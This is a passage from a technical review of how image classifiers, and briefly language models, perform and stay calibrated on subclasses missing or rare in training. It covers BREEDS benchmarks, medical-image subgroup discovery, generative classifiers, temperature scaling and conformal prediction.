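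Results differ greatly between the kinds of shift included in the averages. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues rebalanced the data only while training the output layer. Worst-group accuracy rose by 8.1 percentage points on datasets where a spurious correlate was the main problem, and by 11.9 points where the superclasses differed greatly in size. It did not rise where the main problem was that some attributes were rare. Where the test data contained groups absent from training, accuracy fell by 0.4 points, and it fell by the same amount when they rebalanced the data for the earlier layers instead. On Living17, a set of animal photographs with unseen subclasses, ERM reached 27.7% and the best method only 33.1%.

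Choosing when to stop training mattered about as much as choosing a method. Averaged over six datasets, stopping at the highest overall validation accuracy left worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the best achievable. Stopping at the highest accuracy on the worst superclass left it only 1.8 points below, and this requires no subclass labels. But worst-group accuracy does not measure precision, and models that scored higher on it tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that a larger share of their predictions of some class were wrong.

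### Finding subgroups in medical images without metadata

Hospitals often lack the records needed to divide patients into relevant groups. In 2025, Bissoto and colleagues tried a method that groups images automatically, without diagnoses or patient records. A statistical model divides the images into 15 groups using each image's representation in CLIP, a general network trained on images and text, and the output of the medical classifier under test. On skin lesions, the method found a group of 721 harmless and 17 malignant cases on which the classifier was only 5% accurate.

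To check the method against a known answer, the researchers added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, and made both more common in X-rays of patients with the disease. The method separated all four combinations without any information about the marks.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, extended the work using 223,228 chest X-rays and a classifier for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The classifier's accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the discovered groups and from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by patient and image records. Its sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across the discovered groups, compared with 0.39 to 0.60 across the recorded ones. The group with a sensitivity of 0.10 was mostly men with a high body mass index. If a hospital gave priority to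 scans the classifier labelled "cardiomegaly", nine in ten of that group's scans with an enlarged heart would not be prioritized.

Part of this spread comes from the method. It groups images partly by the classifier's output, so it can gather images that the classifier called positive into one group, which will automatically have high sensitivity and many false alarms. The least accurate group fits this pattern, with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity (the share of unaffected scans correctly cleared) of 0.02. Other differences remain unexplained, including a gap of 24 percentage points in sensitivity between two groups with similar records.

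One poorly performing group contained many patients with pacemakers, so the researchers retrained the classifier with group DRO, using membership of that group as the group label. Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on pacemaker cases. Only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so the improvement could be due to chance.

Discovered groups may be hard for a doctor to interpret. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPRA, a method that instead predicts familiar attributes from the image, such as age bracket, sex or image quality, and uses a small set of images with real records to correct the predicted probabilities. The researchers added it to five training methods and tested each on chest X-rays and on photographs of the retina and of skin lesions. Worst-group accuracy improved in 14 of the 15 combinations, in one case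 from 66.9% to 79.0%. It fell only for deep feature reweighting on chest X-rays, from 77.7% to 74.5%. CAPRA can only use attributes that someone has thought to name, and its worst-group score leaves out very small groups, which might include the rarest subclasses.

*Fairness Beyond Demographics* (Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) groups medical images by appearance alone and then applies existing fairness methods to the clusters. On three datasets, using these clusters instead of recorded age, sex or skin type raised the best method's lowest AUC among the demographic groups from 0.8511 to 0.8686 on average, and shrank the gap between the best and worst groups from 0.0824 to 0.0666. The lowest AUC also rose for four of the other five methods.

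Masroor and colleagues support this with a proof that a demographic group's loss cannot exceed the worst cluster's loss if the group consists of whole clusters. But they also found that the clusters align only weakly with age, sex and skin type. These groups therefore do not consist of whole clusters, so the proof cannot explain the improvement.

### Choosing which examples to label

Hidden subclasses also cause trouble when developers choose which examples to label. In active learning, a partly trained model guides that choice, usually towards examples on which it is uncertain. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) shows how this fails. A model that relies on backgrounds confidently classifies a water bird on land as a land bird, so the photograph is a low priority for labelling, even though its label would help to correct the model.

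Their remedy uses each example's source, such as a hospital or a camera. It averages the model's uncertainty over each source and requests labels from the source with the highest average. They tested it on 4,000 unlabelled images of coloured handwritten digits, a tenth of which reversed the usual link between colour and label. The method needed 67 labels to reach 60% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 257 when taking equal numbers from every source. On tissue images from five hospitals, it reached 90% accuracy on the worst hospital with 66 labels, compared with 322 for the best existing method. The advantage shrank as the researchers mixed the two kinds of digits within each source.

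### Subclasses missing from the data

Even a subclass that is present in the data gets no protection if it is left out of the list of groups. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) shows formally that when the list is incomplete, group DRO either does not improve on ERM for some omitted group or allows a solution that is worse for it. Clustering can help by adding the omitted group to the list.

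None of the methods described here can find a subclass that is absent from the data, because each needs examples of it, labelled or not, before it can group them, give them more weight or request their labels. The grouping method of Bissoto and colleagues can run on new, unlabelled images, but it fits its 15 groups on the validation set, so it would assign an image of an unfamiliar kind to one of those groups.

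In the two-feature example, group DRO classifies the rare subclasses almost perfectly even when they make up a tiny share of the training data, provided the method has their labels. If the data contains none, its worst-case loss covers only the two common subclasses, centred on (4, 4) and (−4, −4). The line farthest from both is v₁ + v₂ = 0, the one that ERM approaches. Both methods then label a new example near (−4, 2) as −1, and a system using that label gives the example whatever value it attaches to −1. The second feature alone would have classified it correctly, but neither objective favours that feature because it does no better on the training data.

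## Tests that hold out whole subclasses from training

A developer with no photographs of Dalmatians cannot measure a model's accuracy on them, but can simulate the situation with breeds that are in the data. The developer leaves some breeds out, trains the model on the rest under the single label "dog", and then tests it on the missing breeds. The seen-unseen gap is the difference between the model's accuracy on new photographs of the breeds used in training and its accuracy on the held-out breeds.

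### Early tests with icons and photographs

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018) describes an early test of this kind on computer icons. The researchers collected 10,000 icons from companies such as Apple and Google, sorted them into 50 broad classes and held out 50 subtypes, such as the ducks in "bird". Three networks trained on the remaining icons put between 57.5% and 60.0% of the held-out icons in the right broad class. A shortage of data does not explain these scores, because the same kinds of network scored 97% to 98% when the researchers held out only one version of an icon that had several, such as one of Google's football drawings.

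The revised paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), replaced the icons with photographs from ImageNet, a large database of labelled pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich picked 25 broad types, including "bird", "fungus" and "vehicle". A subtype counted as seen if it belonged to ImageNet's standard set of 1,000 classes, and as unseen if it appeared only in the larger collection of about 22,000. They retrained only the last layer of networks already trained on the 1,000 classes to predict the 25 types. Every network was noticeably less accurate on unseen subtypes. Newer designs did better on unseen subtypes only to the extent that they were more accurate in general.

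In this second test, most of each network had learned from fine labels, so the results don't show what happens to a concept learned only from a coarse label. The split between seen and unseen subtypes also depended on which ones ImageNet's compilers chose for the standard set, and they may have left out the more obscure ones. Other researchers could not easily follow up the test because the additional classes were no longer public by 2020, as Santurkar and colleagues note.

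### Repairing the WordNet hierarchy

Santurkar and colleagues built BREEDS using only the standard 1,000 classes as subclasses, which they divided at random into training and held-out sets. The photographs in both sets come from the same collection, so differences in how people gathered them cannot explain much of the gap.

The method needs superclasses. ImageNet already has a hierarchy of categories, taken from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings from general to specific, but Santurkar and colleagues found that it is a poor guide to which objects look alike. Some of its groups are abstract. For example, "umbrella" and "roof" are both "coverings", though they look nothing alike. Its level of detail is also uneven, with 25 times as many entries under "dog" as under "cat", so two categories at the same depth can differ greatly in breadth. Finally, an entry can have several parents,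 but the task requires each subclass to belong to only one superclass. In an earlier grouping built directly from WordNet, "covering" and "commodity" shared 49 ImageNet classes, so an image of an apron would have two correct answers.

The researchers therefore edited the hierarchy by hand. They deleted abstract categories and moved their members elsewhere, merged redundant levels, and added levels so that equally specific categories, such as "dog", "cat" and "flower", were at the same depth. They also removed ImageNet classes that didn't fit anywhere in the hierarchy and gave every category a single parent.

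This editing makes the test cleaner, but it also removes many categories defined by what things are for. Rules often concern such categories, like "weapon" and "medicine", and their members may look even less alike than dogs do. The BREEDS results could therefore overstate how well models recognize unseen subclasses of these categories.

### The four tasks

With the repaired hierarchy, a short program can build a task. It takes every category at a chosen depth, keeps those with enough subclasses, randomly draws the same number of subclasses from each, and assigns half of them to training and the other half to testing. Santurkar and colleagues built four tasks, each named after the part of the hierarchy it covers and its number of superclasses.

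| Task | Subclasses per superclass | Example of a superclass | Some training subclasses | Some held-out subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 20 | bird | king penguin, spoonbill | albatross, goose |
| Entity-30 | 8 | building | castle, mosque | palace, grocery store |
| Living-17 | 4 | dog | bloodhound, Pekinese | Great Pyrenees, papillon |
| Non-living-26 | 4 | dwelling | palace, monastery | mobile home, yurt |

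During training the model receives only the superclass labels. The training data includes bloodhounds and Pekinese without breed labels, and no papillons. Because the tasks are balanced, rarity in the training data is unlikely to explain much of the difference in accuracy between the two halves.

The training foxes in Living-17 include the Arctic fox, while the training wolves are coyotes and red wolves. A network that treated white fur, a spurious correlate, as a sign of a fox would make few training errors as a result, but it might mistake the white wolf, one of the held-out subclasses, for a fox.

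Some groupings remain debatable after the repair. Entity-30 includes knee pads under footwear and ears of corn under fruit, and Non-living-26 includes parking meters under timepieces. A network that labels a knee pad "garment" is wrong by the benchmark's labels, though many people would give the same answer. Part of the gap therefore reflects where the researchers drew the superclass boundaries.

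### How much accuracy carries over

Santurkar and colleagues trained six network designs on each task with ERM, using only the training half. (A network pretrained on ImageNet's usual classes would already have seen the held-out subclasses.) In most cases, accuracy fell by more than 30% on the held-out half. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network. The table's last column shows the effect of retraining the network's final layer on the held-out subclasses.

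| Task | Training subclasses | Held-out subclasses | Held-out, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

The lowest held-out score, 41.8%, is far above the 4% expected from guessing among 26 labels. The networks had learned something that applies beyond their training subclasses, but not enough to rely on. Suppose a demolition robot may not touch anything labelled "dwelling", and its classifier learned that label from palaces and monasteries. If its accuracy on yurts matched the average for Non-living-26, the classifier would label about four yurts in ten as dwellings, and the robot would be free to demolish the rest.

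The true figure for yurts could be much better or worse than that, because the drop in accuracy on held-out subclasses varied widely between superclasses, even though accuracy on the training subclasses was fairly even. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that some superclasses may be broader, or that the networks may be more sensitive to changes within them. Yang and colleagues' much lower score for ERM on Living-17 is a worst-group figure, not an average.

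The tasks are hard to rank against each other. Tasks with narrower superclasses should have a milder shift, since the subclasses within each superclass are more alike, but they also have more labels and fewer training images per label.

Networks that were more accurate on the training subclasses also tended to keep a larger share of that accuracy on the held-out ones. On Entity-30, for example, ResNet-18 scored 87.9% and kept 56.9% of it, while the deeper ResNet-34 scored 88.8% and kept 58.2%. Higher accuracy on the training subclasses is therefore mildly encouraging, but it is weak evidence about any particular model. ResNet-50 was more accurate than ResNet-34 on the training subclasses but kept a smaller share, 57.3%.

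### The human comparison

Such a drop would mean little if people could not recognise that the held-out images belonged with the training ones. Santurkar and colleagues checked this with paid online workers. Each worker saw two unnamed groups of 20 training images, one from each of two superclasses, and sorted 12 new images into them. In some trials the new images came from the training subclasses, and in others from the held-out ones. The researchers paired each superclass with three others chosen at random, and three people did each version of the task.

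The workers' accuracy fell only slightly on the held-out subclasses, and on Entity-30 and Living-17 the difference was within the margin of error. The researchers gave DenseNet-121, their best network, the same choice between two superclasses. It clearly beat the workers on the training subclasses but did worse than they did on the held-out ones. The workers also did better with the repaired superclasses than with groups taken directly from WordNet, which supports the manual editing.

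The researchers withheld the group names so that people would have to judge by appearance, but the workers could still use what they already knew. A worker who sees bloodhounds and Pekinese in one group and crabs in the other will think "dogs" at once, and has probably seen a papillon before. Most of the workers were therefore already familiar with the held-out subclasses, which were new to the network. The study shows that people can recognise which images belong together, so the task is fair. It does not establish whether a person who had only ever seen bloodhounds and Pekinese would do better than the network on papillons, because testing that would require objects unfamiliar to everyone involved.

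### Easier and harder splits

A random split of subclasses often leaves close relatives in both the training and held-out sets. In Entity-13, three of the ten training mammals are dogs, including the Samoyed and the Irish wolfhound, and so are six of the ten held-out mammals. Learning to label a Samoyed as a mammal helps a network more with the beagle than with the armadillo, both of which are held out.

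Santurkar and colleagues tested how the choice of split affects accuracy on Entity-13 and Entity-30. In the more benign split, training and held-out subclasses share a parent category in the hierarchy, so most held-out subclasses have a closely related subclass in training. In the more adversarial split, the two groups come from branches that are further apart, as if all the dogs were on one side. Accuracy on the training subclasses was about the same for every split, but accuracy on the held-out subclasses varied drastically and was lowest for the adversarial split.

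A model's accuracy on unseen subclasses therefore depends on which subclasses are held out. The 62.5% for Entity-13 is an average over the subclasses that a random draw left out, but new subclasses outside the laboratory do not arrive at random. A new breed of terrier would resemble the benign case, while a newly discovered order of mammals would be closer to the adversarial one. Anyone using a BREEDS score to predict how far a value attached to "mammal" will extend has to judge which case the new animal is more like.

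### What retraining the last layer recovers

To find out where the failure lies, Santurkar and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each trained network, using labelled photographs of the held-out subclasses. This closed between 58% (on Entity-13) and 81% (on Living-17) of the gap for ResNet-50. Networks trained from the start on the held-out subclasses did even better. The retrained scores are slightly inflated because the researchers chose among 13 learning rates (the size of each training update) by accuracy on the test images.

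Much of the problem thus lies in the output layer. The frozen layers were never trained on papillons, yet they placed them far enough from butterflies and crabs for a simple boundary to separate most of them. The original boundary, fitted to bloodhounds and Pekinese, was in the wrong place for papillons. Once the output layer was retrained, accuracy was about the same on the adversarial splits as on the others. Greater distance between the training and held-out subclasses therefore seems to harm the boundary more than the representation.

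The researchers fitted the new boundary to the held-out breeds alone and then reported scores for those breeds, so the result doesn't show that the network already had one concept of "dog" that covered both halves. Bloodhounds and papillons could occupy separate regions of the representation, each easy to tell from crabs, without any single boundary that takes in both. A system that attaches one value to all dogs needs such a boundary. To test for one, a researcher would have to fit a layer to both halves and score it on both.

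Retraining also requires labelled examples of the new subclasses, and once the model has trained on those, the subclasses are no longer unseen. Yang and colleagues' results showed that rebalancing examples of the old groups does not replace them. The BREEDS experiment used all the training photographs of the held-out subclasses, so it does not show how few would be enough.

### Training methods meant to make models robust

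Some training methods make certain features unreliable, so the network has to use others. Adversarial training slightly alters each image in the way most likely to make the network misclassify it. Random erasing blanks out a block of the image. Stylized training repaints images to disrupt their texture, which should make the network rely more on shape. Santurkar and colleagues compared these methods by relative accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on held-out subclasses divided by its accuracy on training subclasses.

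The gains were small and inconsistent. The weaker of two adversarial training settings raised ResNet-50's relative accuracy from 68.3% to 70.1% on Entity-13, but lowered it from 63.0% to 61.6% on Living-17. Random erasing helped in five of eight comparisons, never by more than 1.5 percentage points. Stylized training lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on the held-out subclasses of Living-17 from 58.2% to 44.0%, which suggests that texture helps models recognise new kinds of animal.

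Adversarial training looked somewhat better after the researchers retrained the last layer, but only for the larger network. With the milder version, ResNet-50 was 0.8 to 2.3 points more accurate on the held-out subclasses of all four tasks, while ResNet-18 was 0.4 to 1.8 points less accurate. In the published version of the paper, Santurkar and colleagues note that these methods help far more against noise and blur, and conclude that unseen subclasses may need different methods.

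### Generative classifiers

Changing what the model learns to predict gives a more promising result. The networks described so far are discriminative, meaning they learn the probability of a label given an image, p(y | x). A generative classifier learns the probability of an image given a label, p(x | y), and chooses the label for which p(x | y) · p(y) is largest. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built such classifiers from diffusion models, the kind of network used in many image generators. The classifier adds random noise to the photograph and has the network predict that noise on the assumption that the picture shows a dog, then a crab, and so on. It chooses the label that gives the smallest prediction error.

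Li and colleagues tested generative classifiers on Living-17 and Entity-30 and compared them with the discriminative models from the original BREEDS study. When the two kinds of model were equally accurate on the training subclasses, the generative classifiers were more accurate on the held-out ones. The advantage was much larger on Entity-30 than on Living-17.

The proposed explanation is that a discriminative network can stop learning once a few features, spurious or not, fit the training labels. A generative network has to account for the whole image, so it keeps learning about the other features. In an experiment with online comments, the training signal from the common groups quickly faded for a discriminative model but not for a generative one. Generative classifiers also did better where the difficult subclasses were rare but still in the training data. On Waterbirds, their worst-group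 accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for ERM without pretraining.

The comparison on BREEDS is somewhat uneven because the diffusion network had 395 million parameters (adjustable numbers), about 15 times as many as ResNet-50, and worked on images compressed by a separate pretrained network. On other datasets, Li and colleagues found that larger discriminative models did not close the gap. Replacing the pretrained compressor with a simple one fitted to the training data improved results on two datasets but lowered the Waterbirds score to 61.7%. They did not report either check for BREEDS. They acknowledge that the method is also too slow for most practical uses because it runs the network many times for every candidate label.

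A simpler generative method, linear discriminant analysis, shows when the approach should help with an unseen subclass. It treats each label as a bell-shaped cloud of points. When the features vary independently, it weights each one by the difference between the two labels' averages divided by the feature's variance. In the earlier two-feature example with the rare subclasses missing, the training data consist of clouds centred on (4, 4) and (−4, −4), so the averages differ by 8 on both features. Suppose the first feature has a variance of 4 within each cloud and the second a variance of 1. The weights are then 8/4 = 2 and 8/1 = 8, and a new example at (−4, 2) gets a total of

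2 × (−4) + 8 × 2 = 8

which is positive, so the method gives it the correct label, +1. If both features had a variance of 1, the weights would be equal, the total would be 8 × (−4) + 8 × 2 = −16, and the method would make the same mistake as ERM.

The method therefore extends a label correctly when the feature that defines it varies less among the training examples than the spurious feature. Li and colleagues found the same dependence in simulations with a defining feature, a spurious feature and many noisy ones. The generative method barely used the spurious feature after as few as 16 training examples. When they made the defining feature four times as spread out, the generative method did worse than the discriminative one on both common and rare groups.

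## How confident classifiers are on subclasses they have not seen

A classifier that often mislabels new subclasses does less damage if its confidence falls along with its accuracy, because a system can then pass low-confidence cases to a person. To test whether this happens, Su and colleagues trained image classifiers from random weights on superclass labels alone, holding some subclasses out of both training and validation. They compared the classifiers' confidence on the held-out subclasses with their confidence on new photographs of the training subclasses.

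The tests used five sets of photographs: Living-17 and Non-living-26 (both from BREEDS), CIFAR-100, ImageNet-25 (25 broad ImageNet types chosen by Hendrycks and Dietterich), and iNaturalist (living things sorted by species). The researchers trained two network designs on CIFAR-100 and five on each of the other sets.

### Accuracy falls much further than confidence

To measure calibration, the researchers sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence and took the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, is the expected calibration error. It is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. Besides the seen-unseen gap in accuracy, the researchers measured two others:
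- confidence gap = average confidence on seen subclasses − average confidence on unseen subclasses
- calibration gap = calibration error on unseen subclasses − calibration error on seen subclasses

On Living-17, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 89.2% on subclasses it had seen to 56.8% on unseen ones, while its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 84.4%. It mislabelled about 43 of every 100 photographs of unseen animals, although its confidence implied about 16 mistakes. Its calibration error rose from 4.5 to 27.6 percentage points.

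| ResNet-50, seen → unseen | Accuracy (%) | Confidence (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 91.0 → 60.7 | 93.4 → 82.3 | 2.5 → 21.7 |
| Living-17 | 89.2 → 56.8 | 93.4 → 84.4 | 4.5 → 27.6 |
| Non-living-26 | 84.0 → 45.3 | 88.1 → 71.8 | 4.4 → 26.5 |
| iNaturalist | 76.2 → 63.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 10.3 → 19.3 |

The other designs gave similar results. Accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points on iNaturalist and by 29 to 40 points on the other datasets, while confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points. Calibration error rose by 5 to 28 points across all 22 combinations of network and dataset. Newer designs did no better. ViT-B/16, a transformer, had the largest calibration gap on both ImageNet-25 and Living-17.

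On unseen subclasses, confidence was also a worse guide to which answers were right. In Living-17, a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time on seen subclasses and 75% of the time on unseen ones. A system that acts only on confident labels will therefore still give many members of a new subclass the value of a wrong label.

### Comparison with damaged photographs

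Networks often become overconfident when their accuracy falls for other reasons, such as blurred or noisy images. To test whether new subclasses are a special case, Su and colleagues damaged photographs of the seen subclasses in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity. For each kind of damage, they estimated the severity at which ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it did on the unseen subclasses, then measured how much confidence it lost at that severity. They left out any kind of damage they could not match this way.

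Averaged over four datasets, the damage lowered confidence by 17.3 points, while new subclasses lowered it by 9.9. The difference appeared on every dataset and was largest on Living-17 (19.0 against 8.9). Accuracy fell by the same amount in both cases, so it cannot explain why confidence fell less on new subclasses. The comparison is weakest for iNaturalist, where only three kinds of damage could be matched.

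The network was also overconfident on damaged photographs. On Living-17, its accuracy fell by about 32 points but its confidence fell by only 19. New subclasses made this existing weakness worse. One possible reason is that blur weakens the evidence for every label, while a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar animal can contain strong evidence for the wrong label, as the white wolf's fox-like fur might. The experiment did not test this explanation.

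### More subclasses in training

The iNaturalist test uses 25 biological orders as superclasses, and the unseen subclasses are species missing from training. The networks trained on 3,427 species, an average of 137 per order, compared with two subclasses per superclass in Living-17. Su and colleagues attribute the milder drop to this dense sampling. With so many species per order, a new one is likely to have a close relative in the training set, much as in the more benign BREEDS splits.

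The datasets differ in other ways too. The iNaturalist networks had about four times as many training images as the Living-17 networks, and they were less accurate on seen subclasses, so they had less accuracy to lose. Their calibration gap was small, but ResNet-50 already had a calibration error of 10.3 points on seen species, and its confidence on unseen species was 19 points too high.

ImageNet-25 allows a comparison within one dataset, because its superclasses have anywhere from 1 to 117 training subclasses.

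| Superclass | Training subclasses | Accuracy, seen (%) | Accuracy, unseen (%) | Calibration error, unseen (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 117 | 98.7 | 96.0 | 2.2 |
| Bird | 34 | 97.7 | 91.3 | 3.5 |
| Vegetable | 11 | 93.3 | 49.7 | 27.5 |
| Footwear | 4 | 86.7 | 59.7 | 20.6 |
| Big cat | 3 | 96.0 | 5.3 | 80.6 |
| Fungus | 1 | 70.9 | 17.3 | 56.3 |

The network tended to be less overconfident on unseen subclasses when the superclass had more training subclasses. The rank correlation was −0.82, where −1 would mean the pattern had no exceptions. Once the researchers accounted for the number of training subclasses, accuracy on the seen subclasses did not help predict overconfidence. For big cats, for example, the network was 96% accurate on the kinds it had seen but barely better than guessing on the others, where its confidence was about 86%.

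Keeping only the better-sampled half of the superclasses reduced average overconfidence from 21.6 to 10.2 points, but the number of subclasses could not be used to predict which individual superclasses would fail. Footwear, for example, did better than vegetables with fewer than half as many subclasses.

In ImageNet-25, superclasses with more subclasses also have more photographs, which might explain their smaller calibration gap. To test this, the researchers trained ResNet-50 with one to four subclasses per superclass while keeping the number of photographs fixed. The gap fell from 30.6 points with one subclass to 28.9, 23.8 and 22.6 with two, three and four. This is good evidence that having more subclasses itself helps, although the experiment covers only a small part of the range from 1 to 117 subclasses.

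Adding subclasses seems to have reduced calibration error on unseen ones by making the network more accurate, not less confident. Accuracy on unseen subclasses rose from 26.1% to 45.8%, while calibration error fell by less, from 32.5 to 25.8 points. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, as in the main results, average confidence rose from about 59% to 72%.

### Recalibrating on the subclasses that are available

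Temperature scaling is a standard way to correct overconfidence after training. A network computes a score s for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by a number T before the conversion:

p(j) = exp(s_j / T) / Σ exp(s_k / T)

If two labels have scores of 3 and 0, the network's confidence is 95% at temperature T = 1 and 82% at T = 2. The label with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Developers choose T using the validation set.

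Su and colleagues chose T using new photographs of the seen subclasses, as a developer without examples of the unseen ones would have to. On Living-17, this lowered ResNet-50's calibration error on unseen subclasses from 27.6 to 19.6 points. It helped most on iNaturalist, where the error fell from 19.3 to 8.3 points but was still about six times the error on seen species. Across five designs and four datasets, a calibration gap of 3.3 to 19.4 points remained. Vector scaling, which adjusts each label separately, lowered the error on Living-17 only to 25.3 points, perhaps because it fitted the seen subclasses too closely.

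Fitting the temperature on the seen subclasses gave values between 1.2 and 1.7. Fitting it on labelled photographs of the unseen subclasses instead gave values between about 2 and 3, and reduced the calibration error on those subclasses to between 2 and 5 points. But the higher temperature made the network underconfident on the seen subclasses and raised the error there to about 10 points. A developer would therefore need a way to apply it only to photographs of new subclasses. Even then, temperature scaling would do little to separate right answers from wrong ones, because it mostly keeps the answers in the same order of confidence.

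### Detecting that a subclass is new

The researchers tried three existing scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The first is the classifier's confidence, with low confidence taken as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. The second, the energy score, combines the network's raw scores for all labels. The third, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an image's representation is from the nearest centre of a training class, adjusted for the data's spread in each direction.

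Each score was tested on how often it ranked a random photograph of an unseen subclass as more novel than one of a seen subclass. Guessing gives 0.5. For ResNet-50, using low confidence as the sign of novelty gave 0.72 to 0.74 on the three datasets derived from ImageNet and 0.56 on iNaturalist. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the photographs of seen subclasses, this method caught only 12% to 16% of the photographs of unseen subclasses on the ImageNet datasets and 6% on iNaturalist. The energy score did no better.

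The distance score did slightly worse than guessing, at 0.45 to 0.47, so it tended to rank unseen subclasses as more familiar than seen ones. Su and colleagues suggest that training on coarse labels pulls the subclasses of a superclass together in the representation, and that new subclasses are placed among them. These scores were designed for inputs like the teapot, which belong to no known category. A Dalmatian shares many features with the dogs in the training data, which helps the network label it correctly but makes it harder to recognise as new.

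### Predicting a set of labels

Conformal prediction deals with uncertainty by giving a set of possible labels instead of one. The developer chooses how often the set should contain the correct label, say 90%, and uses held-back calibration examples to decide how large the sets must be. Each calibration example gets a score, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to its correct label. With 99 examples and a 90% target, the threshold for including a label is the 90th-smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set for a new photograph includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3.

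The guarantee requires the new photograph and the calibration examples to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source in the same way. It also holds only on average, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the sets can contain the correct answer too rarely for one subgroup and more often than necessary for another. A model that gives a Dalmatian a probability of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog" would produce a set containing only "cat".

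Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, adapt conformal prediction to cases where the mix of groups changes in an unknown way. They train a second classifier to estimate which group an input comes from, then give more weight to calibration examples from the more likely groups. In one test, they sorted ImageNet classes into 26 groups and drew 100 different mixes of them. With a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage (how often the prediction sets contained the correct label) across the mixes was 2.6 percentage points for the standard method and 0.6 points for one of the new methods.

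This would help at the poodle salon but offers no guarantee for Dalmatians, because Wang and colleagues assume that every test example comes from one of the calibration groups. The second classifier would have to treat a Dalmatian as some mixture of poodle and terrier. Another version of the method needs no group labels and gives more weight to calibration examples with similar representations. It would probably also do poorly on new subclasses whose representations resemble those of familiar ones.

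*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) gives a guarantee for entirely new groups under a different assumption: the groups themselves must be exchangeable, as if the old and new breeds were drawn at random from the same pool. The developer trains the model on some groups and calibrates it on K others. Each calibration group gets a weight of 1/(K + 1), shared equally among its examples. The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to the new group, whose unknown scores are treated as infinitely large.

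This makes the prediction sets large when there are few groups. With a 90% target, K/(K + 1) must be at least 0.9 for the threshold to be finite, so the developer needs at least nine calibration groups. With fewer, every set contains every label. Even with ten, the threshold has to cover 99% of the weighted calibration scores, so the sets are still large. Living-17 has only two training subclasses per superclass, far too few to give each superclass its own guarantee. A developer could pool subclasses from all the superclasses, but the guarantee would then hold only on average over new subclasses, and the method could still fail on nearly all big cats.

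The method also cannot use labelled examples of the new group, even when some exist. In *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) use some of these examples to adjust the predictions and the rest for calibration. They tested their method on simulations and American income data, not images. It still requires the new group to come from the same population as the old ones, and a newly discovered order of mammals might not meet that condition.

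If a classifier outputs a set of possible labels, a system can be cautious in applying a value attached to one of them. The delivery robot could keep two metres away from anything whose set includes "dog", even if "cat" is more likely. The railway could be cautious about granting permission by admitting an animal only if every label in its set is allowed on board.

### Language models and vision-language models

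Su and colleagues tested image classifiers trained from scratch and one pretrained network, which was less overconfident but still had a clear gap. They note that nobody has tested whether language models show the same pattern on unseen subclasses. Studies of related problems provide partial evidence.

Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*, tested 35 models that link images with text, including CLIP. Using the BREEDS hierarchy, they chose a temperature with coarse labels and measured calibration on fine labels, and also did the reverse. Calibration error fell considerably in both directions, almost as much as when the two sets of labels were equally fine. They changed how finely the labels divided the images but did not hold any subclasses out of the models' training, so their result need not conflict with the study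 in which recalibration worked poorly on unseen subclasses.

Adapting a vision-language model to a narrow set of labels can make it overconfident about others. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026) tuned the text prompts that CLIP uses, training on some of the classes in each of 11 datasets and testing on the rest. CoOp, a common tuning method, raised the average calibration error on the remaining classes from 4.43 points to 12.45. Adding terms to the training loss, including one that kept the text representations close to their original average and spread, reduced the error to 4.79. The result shows that narrow training can harm calibration on other labels. It doesn't measure confidence on new subclasses of a known label, because the test classes were new labels whose names the model was given.

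There is good evidence that language models are unevenly calibrated across the kinds of question in the data. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (Li, Khandelwal and Guu, 2024) examined LLaMA-65B on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The model's calibration error over all the questions was lower than in most individual subjects, because overconfidence in some cancelled out underconfidence in others. The researchers trained a second model to correct the confidence for a given mix of subjects, using 20 unlabelled questions from that mix. They report that this also worked on kinds of text held out of the second model's training, though the original language model may have been trained on them.

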